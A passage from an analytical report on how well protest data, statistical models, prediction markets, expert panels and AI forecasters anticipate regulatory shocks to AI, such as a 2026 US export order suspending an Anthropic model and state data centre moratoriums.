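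At 5:21 p.m. on Friday the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all access to both models by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw.

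The order's legal form helps explain its speed. It was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a normal rule would have required. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein identifies it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress that the order did not go through a review by several departments and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

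The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the flaw could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Both sides described the dispute as one about security, and neither mentioned public opinion. Kessler testified that the order rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

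Protest data could not have been used to predict this decision, because nobody had protested to demand Fable 5's withdrawal. The few people involved in the decision worked at Amazon and in government and communicated in private. The Commerce Department did not need support from voters, legislators or a local council, so it did not have to wait for a coalition to form. Polls had shown widespread worry about AI for three years and would have looked the same on 11 June whether or not an order was coming.

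A forecaster could have learned more from the company's relations with the government. Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Axios described a bitter four-month standoff. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no apparent plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which suggests to critics that hostility to Anthropic played a part.

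Even a forecaster who followed this quarrel closely would have struggled to predict the date of the export order. The hostility had lasted for months without one, and the government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. An executive order of 2 June had just set up a voluntary way for companies to share new models with officials. An expert panel that finished forecasting on 10 June gave a one-in-four chance of a government restricting a model's release by 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The launch was probably the best timing signal, because the danger that worried officials depended on public access.

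The restriction was short. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. It had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often, and it had promised officials earlier access to powerful models. Forecasting how long the order would last would have required different evidence from forecasting the order itself. The government had reason to end it quickly because a long ban on a leading American product could have damaged confidence in the whole industry.

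### Two open letters and no pause

Broad opposition is not always followed by a reversal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and prominent AI researchers, but no laboratory paused in response.

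In October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be safe and the public strongly supported building them. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, an adviser to the Vatican on AI, and several actors and musicians. No prohibition followed in the United States, where, according to S&P Global, the framework for releasing powerful models was still voluntary in July 2026.

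The Statement probably drew more kinds of people than the opposition in any of the five reversals, so a forecaster who relied on breadth would have raised a false alarm. The list looks much weaker when judged by who signed it, since very few signatories held an office that could impose a ban, and those who wanted one had no obvious way to punish a government that refused. The governors who opposed the Senate's ban were fewer and less varied, but senators from their own party had to work with them.

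Adding a name to a website is also easy and unsurprising, and Lohmann's theory of protest suggests that people reveal more about their views when they do something difficult or unexpected. A politician could infer from 100,000 signatures that many people disliked the idea of superintelligence, but polls already showed that.

Both letters made demands that were harder to meet than those of the successful campaigns. English ministers could switch to teachers' grades in a day, and senators only had to delete a section. No single official could prohibit superintelligence worldwide, and a government that acted alone would worry about rivals. The 2023 letter asked companies to give up their main commercial project because of harms that had not yet happened.

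The letters can be judged false alarms only against a deadline. The 2023 letter clearly failed on its own terms, because it asked for an immediate pause and none followed. The Statement set no date, so its supporters can reasonably say it is too early to judge. Either letter may also have made other regulation more likely, which a question about pauses would not measure.

### Forty-three disputes over AI systems

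Pi and colleagues studied a wider sample of 43 disputes over AI systems, including England's algorithm and the 2023 letter. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike" and got 296 results. After adding cases from two earlier studies and the news and removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, and stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new patterns.

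In 16 of the 43 disputes (37%), someone abandoned the system or the contested practice. Six ended with symbolic changes or none, and seven were still unresolved with no other outcome on record. The rest led to repairs, compensation or new policies. Pi and colleagues record how many of four kinds of opponents took part in each dispute: affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' or professional bodies, and regulators. Counting their entries gives a rough measure of how broad the opposition was.

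| Kinds of opponents | Disputes | System or practice abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 1 (17%) |
| Two | 34 | 13 (38%) |
| Three | 3 | 2 (67%) |

The pattern is consistent with breadth helping, but 34 of the 43 disputes have exactly two kinds of opponents, which leaves only nine in the top and bottom rows. The study also counts everyone who took part at any point, including anyone who joined when success was already likely, so a forecaster would have seen a narrower coalition at the start.

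Institutions abandoned the system in 7 of the 14 disputes that involved workers' or professional bodies (50%) and in 9 of the other 29 (31%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time.

Google employees were among the vocal opponents of two of the company's contracts, but succeeded only against the first. In 2018 over 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Employees have also campaigned since 2021 against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. That contract bars its providers from ending the service because of a boycott, which made it harder for Google to give in.

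Pi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the quickest cases. England's algorithm, a vaccine allocation formula at Stanford, an American eating-disorder chatbot and a South Korean chatbot called Lee Luda each ended in the same year that the dispute over it began. In each case the harm was immediate, people could blame a particular decision, and the institution had an easy alternative. Within days, managers at Stanford went back to allocating vaccines themselves.

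The study codes 13 disputes as settled in the year they began, and seven of them ended in abandonment. These durations are not fully reliable, since one of the 13 is a wage dispute at McDonald's whose summary describes lawsuits from 2014 and continuing proceedings.

The 37% figure would make a poor base rate. One of the two earlier studies that supplied cases focused on systems that institutions had dropped, which inflates the share of abandonments. Pi and colleagues also chose publicised disputes, and many complaints never reach the press. The sample can't help forecast shocks without opposition, because every case had to have opponents to qualify. A decision like the American order of 12 June could not have entered the sample unless somebody had first campaigned for it.

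### How many shocks would a coalition-based forecast miss?

A forecaster who watched only for organised coalitions would have had more than a year's warning of the reversals in South Korea and Britain, and a few weeks' warning of the reversal of the Senate's ban. The forecaster would have had no useful warning of the reversals of England's decision and the American order, and so would have missed two of the five.

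Counting regulatory shocks instead of reversals changes the share of cases the forecaster would have missed. The Senate and British decisions restricted nobody, and South Korean publishers had seven months' notice from the Assembly's first vote. Only the English and American decisions clearly qualify as shocks, and the forecaster would have missed both. If New York's halt on data centre permits, which followed a visible campaign, is included, the forecaster would have missed two of the three.

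These percentages are not very reliable. The five reversals are well-known cases that differ usefully from one another, not a random sample. Even if they were random, two misses out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Estimating a share near 40% to within ten points would take roughly 90 shocks, from a list compiled without looking at who opposed what. The cases do support the weaker claim that a forecast based only on coalitions will miss some large shocks, including one that removed a leading model from sale within hours.

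The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain. Three of the five broad coalitions here won and the two open letters failed, but the list started from known reversals, so it probably overstates how often coalitions win. Of the roughly fifteen states with proposals to halt data centres, only New York had imposed a halt by mid-July.

Forecasters can account for reversals that no coalition pushed for by adding a background rate. If c is the yearly chance of a reversal caused by organised opposition, and b is the yearly chance of one caused by a security decision or an official's private judgement, the chance of at least one reversal in a year is 1 − (1 − c)(1 − b), provided the two are independent. With c at 10% and b at 5%, that chance is 14.5%.

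It is hard to set b because there was only one order like that of 12 June in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. That implies a chance of about 25% a year that some leading model would face one, but the true figure could be under 1% or as high as 80%. It has probably risen, because models have become more useful for cyberattacks and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

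## How well have models, markets and expert panels forecast such events?

The order of 12 June 2026 is the only one of its kind so far, so nobody has a track record of forecasting such orders. Researchers have much more practice forecasting related events, such as civil wars, uprisings and street protests, and in one case an independent organisation scored their forecasts. Markets and expert panels have begun to put probabilities on restrictions on AI itself, but few of those questions have resolved.

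### Political instability two years ahead

Academics in the Political Instability Task Force, which the US Central Intelligence Agency funds, built one of the best-known forecasting models in political science. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues studied civil wars, mass killings by governments and sudden losses of democracy or central authority between 1955 and 2003. They counted 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years (one country in one year), a rate of 1.9%.

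"A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" adapted a method for studying rare diseases, because outbreaks of instability are also rare. It matched each country that had one of the 117 outbreaks with three countries from the same region that stayed stable around that time, and compared them two years before the outbreak. The final model uses four of the many variables tested: the type of political system, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and government discrimination against a minority. The political system mattered most. The odds of instability in partial democracies with bitter factional politics were about 37 times those in full autocracies.

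In the best test of the model, Goldstone and colleagues estimated it from earlier data only for each year from 1995 to 2004, then ranked the world's stable countries by risk.

| | Instability two years later | Still stable |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by risk | 18 | 233 |
| Everyone else | 3 | 992 |

The fifth of countries ranked most at risk contained 18 of the 21 outbreaks of instability. A country flagged this way had a 7% chance of instability, about four times the base rate of 1.7%, so 93% of the warnings were false alarms. An unflagged country had a 0.3% chance.

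This ranking barely improves the Brier score, as is usual with rare events. Forecasting a 7.2% probability for flagged countries and 0.3% for the rest would have given an average score of 0.0158, against 0.0166 for forecasting 1.7% for every country. The ranking is much more useful for deciding which countries to watch than you would expect from its small effect on the score.

Goldstone and colleagues also tried adding measures of protest and political violence to their four variables, to check that "factionalism" wasn't just measuring unrest. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. This is some evidence against relying on protest to predict political change, and it fits the nuclear cases, where party conflict and open institutions predicted policy better than the strength of the movement. But civil wars differ greatly from permit rules, and a yearly count of protests is a crude measure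 of opposition.

A later re-test found that the model's accuracy had fallen significantly and that the Arab uprisings of 2011 did not fully explain the fall, according to PoliSciData's *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*. The causes of instability may have changed. A model of AI restrictions would face this problem sooner, because nearly all its data would come from 2025 and 2026.

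### Protests a week ahead

The EMBERS computer system forecast protests in ten Latin American countries from November 2012 onwards. It read tweets, news, blogs, Facebook event pages, food prices and exchange rates, and issued about 40 warnings a day. Each warning gave a date, a city, a cause, the kind of people who would protest, and a probability (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*).

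EMBERS emailed its warnings to the American intelligence research agency that paid for it. The non-profit MITRE, rather than the system's developers, compared them with a list of protests that human analysts had compiled from newspapers. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports the results after 12, 24 and 36 months. Its probability score is one minus the Brier score, so the table converts it back to a Brier score. The last row is a comparison calculated from the paper's figures.

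| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests that EMBERS forecast | 80% | 65% | 79% |
| Warnings that matched a protest | 59% | 94% | 87% |
| Average lead time | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days |
| Brier score of the warnings | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Brier score if every warning had the same, correct average probability | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

These are good results, and by month 36 EMBERS had met or nearly met all its sponsor's targets. But the probabilities it gave its warnings added little. Giving every warning the same probability, equal to the share that turned out to be right, would have scored slightly better each time. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but the comparison suggests that the system's skill lay in choosing which warnings to issue.

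The scoring was also fairly generous. A warning could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date, and these ten countries had hundreds of protests a month. Lead time was measured to the day a newspaper reported the protest, so a warning issued after the protest but before the report could still count. Comparing EMBERS with a simple forecast based on recent protest rates is more informative. On a quality scale from 0 to 4, which gives points for the right date, place, cause and participants, EMBERS beat that forecast by about 0.4 under the lenient matching rules and by about 1.0 when the place also had to be within 300 kilometres.

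EMBERS's success depended heavily on people announcing protests in advance. In June 2013 a rise in bus fares set off the largest demonstrations in Brazil's recent history. EMBERS missed the start but forecast the later growth, and about 68% of its warnings in that period came from the part of the system that searched for calls to protest. In December 2014 it underestimated nationwide protests in Mexico, partly because it could not read the hashtag "#1Dmx" as 1 December.

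Muthiah and colleagues distinguish protests with a known cause and date, which organisers have usually announced, from those with a known cause but no known date. The second kind begins when an event triggers long-standing anger, as in Brazil. They think the hard part is knowing which events will be triggers, and forecasters of reversals have the same problem. A system like EMBERS would probably have forecast the data centre protests of 18 July 2026, because organisers had registered the sites, but it would not have forecast the order that Governor Hochul signed four days earlier.

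### Places are easier to predict than dates

Campaigns against AI resemble nonviolent uprisings more than civil wars. *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (Chenoweth and Ulfelder, 2017) compared four theories of why such uprisings begin, based on four different factors: grievances, modernisation, the resources available to organisers, and the openings that the political system offers them. Political openings predicted best, both in the data used to build the models and in data held back for testing.

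Chenoweth and Ulfelder then combined the strongest variables from all four theories to forecast major uprisings in 2011 and 2012, with mixed results. They suggest giving more weight to what people choose to do and less to a country's slowly changing conditions. That may be right, but those years also included the Arab uprisings, which many other forecasters missed.

The clearest evidence that places are easier to predict than dates comes from Colombia and Indonesia, which have unusually detailed records of local violence. The data covered Colombia from 1988 to 2005 and Indonesia from 1998 to 2014 (The World, 2019). In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022) combined these records with hundreds of yearly risk factors and used several machine-learning methods to predict violence a year ahead. The models reliably identified places where violence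 was high and persistent, but predicted new outbreaks and escalations poorly. Bazzi and colleagues conclude that even this best case falls short of a workable early-warning system.

A first restriction on data centres is more like a new outbreak than a persistent hot spot. A model could probably learn from events in 2026 that Ohio's townships are likely to keep adopting moratoriums, which would be useful to a developer. It is harder to predict which state without restrictions will see one next.

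In *Data Center Investors Face Growing Risk From Local Opposition* (January 2026), Jack Painter, an energy analyst at the policy consultancy Capstone, argued that rural counties were more likely than established data centre markets to impose moratoriums. He also expected more trouble where "home rule" lets local governments legislate independently than under Dillon's Rule, where counties can act only as state law allows. He named Texas as a Dillon's Rule state, and Hill County, Texas, later rescinded its moratorium under legal pressure.

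Painter's forecast was broadly right about the direction of local policy, and its reasoning about legal powers has held up fairly well. But Painter gave no probabilities or numbers, and discussed state permitting rules without mentioning a statewide halt like the one New York legislators proposed the following month. Researchers could still test the claim about legal powers by comparing restriction rates in home-rule and Dillon's Rule counties.

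### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. They are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, including ACLED's list of protests and conflicts. Its index runs from 0% to 100%, and an uninformed guess scores 50%. In mid-2026 Lightning Rod, an AI company, reported a median score of 69.3% for superforecasters.

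The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), and projected parity for late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that by July 2026, earlier than projected, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions.

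A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids that problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points a question, a margin statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

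These results do not settle how well AI systems would forecast a regulatory shock. A forecaster can do well on questions about next month's protest count by looking up the recent rate, but New York's halt had no precedent. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that the open question is how far the systems' success carries over to less conventional questions. One example is a conditional forecast of how likely a state is to halt data centres if its governor wins re-election.

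### Two markets on data centre moratoriums

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 54 cents implies a probability of about 54%. In June 2026 the exchange Kalshi offered a contract on whether any state would enact a data centre moratorium that year. CoinRithm's *Will any state enact a data center moratorium in 2026?* (2026), a page that collects prices from several exchanges, showed the contract at 54%.

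That price of 54 cents was based on almost no trading. Ten cents' worth of contracts had changed hands in the previous 24 hours, and only about $30 was available to trade, so anyone with $50 could have changed the apparent forecast. The best offer to buy was 47 cents and the best offer to sell was 52, so the 54 was probably left over from an earlier trade. The midpoint, 49.5, is a better estimate.

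Under Kalshi's rules, an executive order counts once the governor has signed it, the state has published it and it has legal effect. New York's order seems to qualify, and Fortune (2026) described it as a moratorium. But it applies only to sites of 50 megawatts or more, and Kalshi's question was about a "moratorium, pause, or ban on new data center construction or permitting". Someone could reasonably argue that a partial halt doesn't meet that description, though "yes" seems the more natural answer.

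Polymarket, a rival exchange, offered a contract on a similar question with a very different rule. It pays if "a bill erecting a qualifying moratorium" on AI data centres "anywhere in the United States" becomes law by the end of 2026, according to Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*. The contract had attracted more money than Kalshi's, but its 260 traders had exchanged only $38,162.

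In March 2026, with 294 days left, PolyPulse's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* listed the contract at 25.5%. By mid-May, Struct showed trades at 91 to 94 cents, most of them for less than $100. Nothing in state politics justified the rise. Maine's governor had vetoed her state's bill in April, and New York's legislature had not yet voted.

The words "anywhere in the United States" are the likeliest explanation. Scores of towns and counties had adopted moratoriums by then, so the event had already happened if a local ordinance counted as a bill. Let b be the chance that the exchange accepts local laws, and s the chance of a state or federal law if it does not. Then

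price = b + (1 − b) × s.

If s was 30%, a price of 0.91 implies that b was (0.91 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 87%. If s was 10%, b was 90%. In both cases, the price mostly reflected how traders read one sentence. Quoting it as a 91% chance of a statewide halt would have badly misstated what traders believed.

New York's order did not settle this contract, because an order is not a bill. Hochul's staff told Axios that she chose an order so she could act as quickly as possible while continuing to negotiate with legislators. The distinction matters because a law would bind future governors, as Galaxy, an investment firm with a data centre campus in Texas, points out. Still, a trader who correctly predicted in March that New York would halt large data centres could have bought this contract and lost money.

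A third market shows that an automatically collected price can be misleading. On Manifold, people could bet play money on whether Hochul would sign the legislature's bill by the end of the year. The price was 50%, but CoinRithm's *Will Gov. Hochul sign New York's data center moratorium (S10642/A11560) into law* (2026) listed zero forecasters. The 50% was probably just the starting price and carried no information.

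Insider trading would cause a different problem. If a governor's staff traded, the price would become more accurate in the last days before a decision, but that would not show that outsiders could have predicted the decision from the opposition they could see. Bloomberg Government's *NY State Workers Partially Banned From Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in April Hochul barred state employees from using non-public government information to trade on these markets. Insider trading is hard to rule out in a market so small that one informed person could set the price.

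### An expert panel and the order of 12 June

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute reported that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

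If each date means the end of that year, these answers imply a chance of about 11% to 15% a year, or roughly 1% in the month after the survey closed. The order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed but did not count, because the question covered only restrictions on releasing models and the company had already released them. An order on 8 June would probably have counted.

The panel's reasons are at least as informative as its probabilities. Panelists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and the powers that the EU's AI Act would give regulators in August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that companies would hold back models voluntarily, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. The second group was arguably right about the form government action would take, but expected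 it too late.

If the question had included restrictions on released models, the June order would have resolved it as yes. The 25% forecast for 2028 would then have scored 0.56, the 50% forecast for 2030 would have scored 0.25, and the 75% forecast for 2034 would have scored 0.06. The panel's organisers said in their report that they would watch news about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for any government action that met their criteria.

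By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions from an earlier panel had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that subject experts and superforecasters had done equally well on them, and much better than educated members of the public. But both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI. If experts continue to do so, they may also expect restrictions to arrive later than they do, at least where governments are reacting to what new models can do.

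### Predictions that are hard to score

The most prominent prediction about data centres and elections came without a probability. In October 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that local opposition to data centres would take the United States "by storm" and sway some of the 2026 midterm or gubernatorial elections. The first part was clearly right, as there were 534 local restrictions in 2026 and opponents won nearly all of November's local ballots. It is less clear that data centres swayed any particular race for governor or Congress.

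State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics* would count the prediction as correct if a campaign ad, debate, poll, candidate's platform or post-election analysis showed that an AI infrastructure project "materially shaped" a race. An ad can show that a candidate thought the issue mattered, but not that it changed the result. The prediction was nearly certain to succeed under a loose reading of this criterion, while a strict reading would require estimating how the election would have gone without data centres.

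The report's precedents from 2025 were good evidence that the issue was growing. In Georgia, two Democrats unseated utility regulators with more than 62% of the vote, in races that were mostly about power bills. In Tucson, Arizona, the council rejected a large data centre 7–0, but the project went ahead through the county and a state utility approval. A forecaster who counted the vote as a successful restriction would have wrongly expected the project to stop.

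People have made clearer predictions about protests against AI. Manifold ran a market, *Large anti-AI protest in a Western country by EOY2025?*, on whether at least 10,000 people would take part in such a protest by the end of 2025, and it resolved no. Only a handful of people traded, and the most successful made 52 units of play money. Scoring the forecast would require the last price before the market closed, and even that would reflect the views of very few people with little at stake.

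*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a protest of 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026. It can't be given a Brier score because it didn't attach a probability to the protest. If the scattered data centre protests of July 2026 drew more than 10,000 people in total, somebody could call the scenario roughly right about the numbers and wrong about the place. A good forecasting question prevents this kind of dispute by stating in advance how many people must protest, in how many places and according to whose count.

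Forecasts of federal legislation are easier to judge. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked many volunteers whether the United States would enact a law before 1 January 2026 that substantively regulated AI, and averaged their forecasts. Its *Forecasted Questions* (2025) shows a consensus of 1% in early December, unchanged since June. A similar Polymarket question about an AI safety bill resolved no, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. The volunteers' confident forecast therefore seems to have been right.

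On another question, whether the United States would introduce new export controls on AI chips, cloud access or models in 2025, the RAND consensus fell from 56% at the end of July to 10% in early December. The shorter time left before the deadline could explain most of that drop. If the daily risk had stayed constant, a 56% chance over five months would have shrunk to about 13% over the remaining 26 days. A falling forecast is therefore weak evidence that a backlash or a threat of regulation is fading, unless each forecast covers the same length of time.

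### Scores for a handful of forecasts

The table gives the Brier score that each forecast earns if the answer is yes and if it is no.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if yes | Score if no | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: federal AI law in 2025 (June 2025) | 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | No |
| Kalshi: state moratorium in 2026 (June 2026) | 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 | Yes, if a partial halt counts |
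| Polymarket: moratorium bill in 2026 (March 2026) | 25.5% | 0.56 | 0.07 | Depends on local laws |
| Polymarket: the same (May 2026) | 91% | 0.01 | 0.83 | Depends on local laws |
| LEAP: release restricted by 2028 (June 2026) | 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | Still open |

Only the first two are close enough to a result to be worth comparing with a base rate, and both concern an event that had apparently never happened. A simple rule for such events gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. Counting from 2017, when Miklian's record of data centre restrictions begins, the rule gives 10% for 2025 and 9% for 2026. Adjusting for the months left in each year as of June lowers these to about 6% and 5%.

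The base-rate forecast scores 0.004 on the federal law and 0.90 on the state moratorium, an average of about 0.45, where lower is better. The RAND crowd and the Kalshi price together average about 0.11, roughly a quarter of that. But the ranking would reverse if Kalshi decided that New York's order doesn't count under its rules and no state enacted another halt by the end of the year. The base-rate average would then fall to 0.003 and the other would rise to 0.15, about fifty times as high.

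The choice of base rate matters almost as much. By mid-June two legislatures had passed a moratorium, so a forecaster could have used the rate at which governors accept one. Only Maine's governor had decided by then, and had refused. The same rule, with one refusal in place of n years, gives a probability of one third, which would have scored 0.44 if the outcome was yes. Kalshi's 54% did better than that too, but it is too close to a coin toss, which scores 0.25 either way, to show much foresight.

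### How many questions would show skill

Suppose restrictions happen in 20% of cases, and a skilled forecaster can sort the cases into two equal groups with true chances of 30% and 10%. Someone who always says 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and the skilled forecaster has one of 0.15. That is an average lead of only 0.01 per question, but the gap between their scores on a single question typically varies by about 0.08 by chance. The skilled forecaster would need about 240 resolved questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. If the true chances were 35% and 5%, the forecaster would need about 100 questions.

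Nobody has nearly that many resolved questions about AI backlash, and the shortage is worse than a simple count suggests because the outcomes are connected. When concern about electricity bills rose across the country in 2026, it raised the chance of a restriction almost everywhere at once. A forecaster's results on fifty county questions would therefore have depended on a single judgement about whether that concern would rise.

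Who chooses the questions also matters. People tend to write market questions about topics already in the news, so surprises like the order of 12 June are less likely to appear. LEAP asked in advance about government restrictions, which is rare and useful, but defined them too narrowly to include the one that came two days later. A better question would have used several thresholds, such as a restriction before release, a restriction after release, and any order that makes a company withdraw a model for at least a day. Researchers could then have scored the same panel on the events that companies would want to insure against, whatever their legal form.

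AI systems could produce enough forecasts to measure their accuracy, since they forecast far more cheaply than people can. Before each month begins, someone could publish an AI system's estimates of the chance of a first restriction in each American county. Within a year, tens of thousands of these forecasts would have resolved. They would not be independent of one another, but there would be enough to test whether the system ranks counties better than a simple list of those with a newly announced project. Statewide halts and orders against a single AI model will remain too rare for this, so forecasts of them will need wide margins for error and reasoning that people can check.
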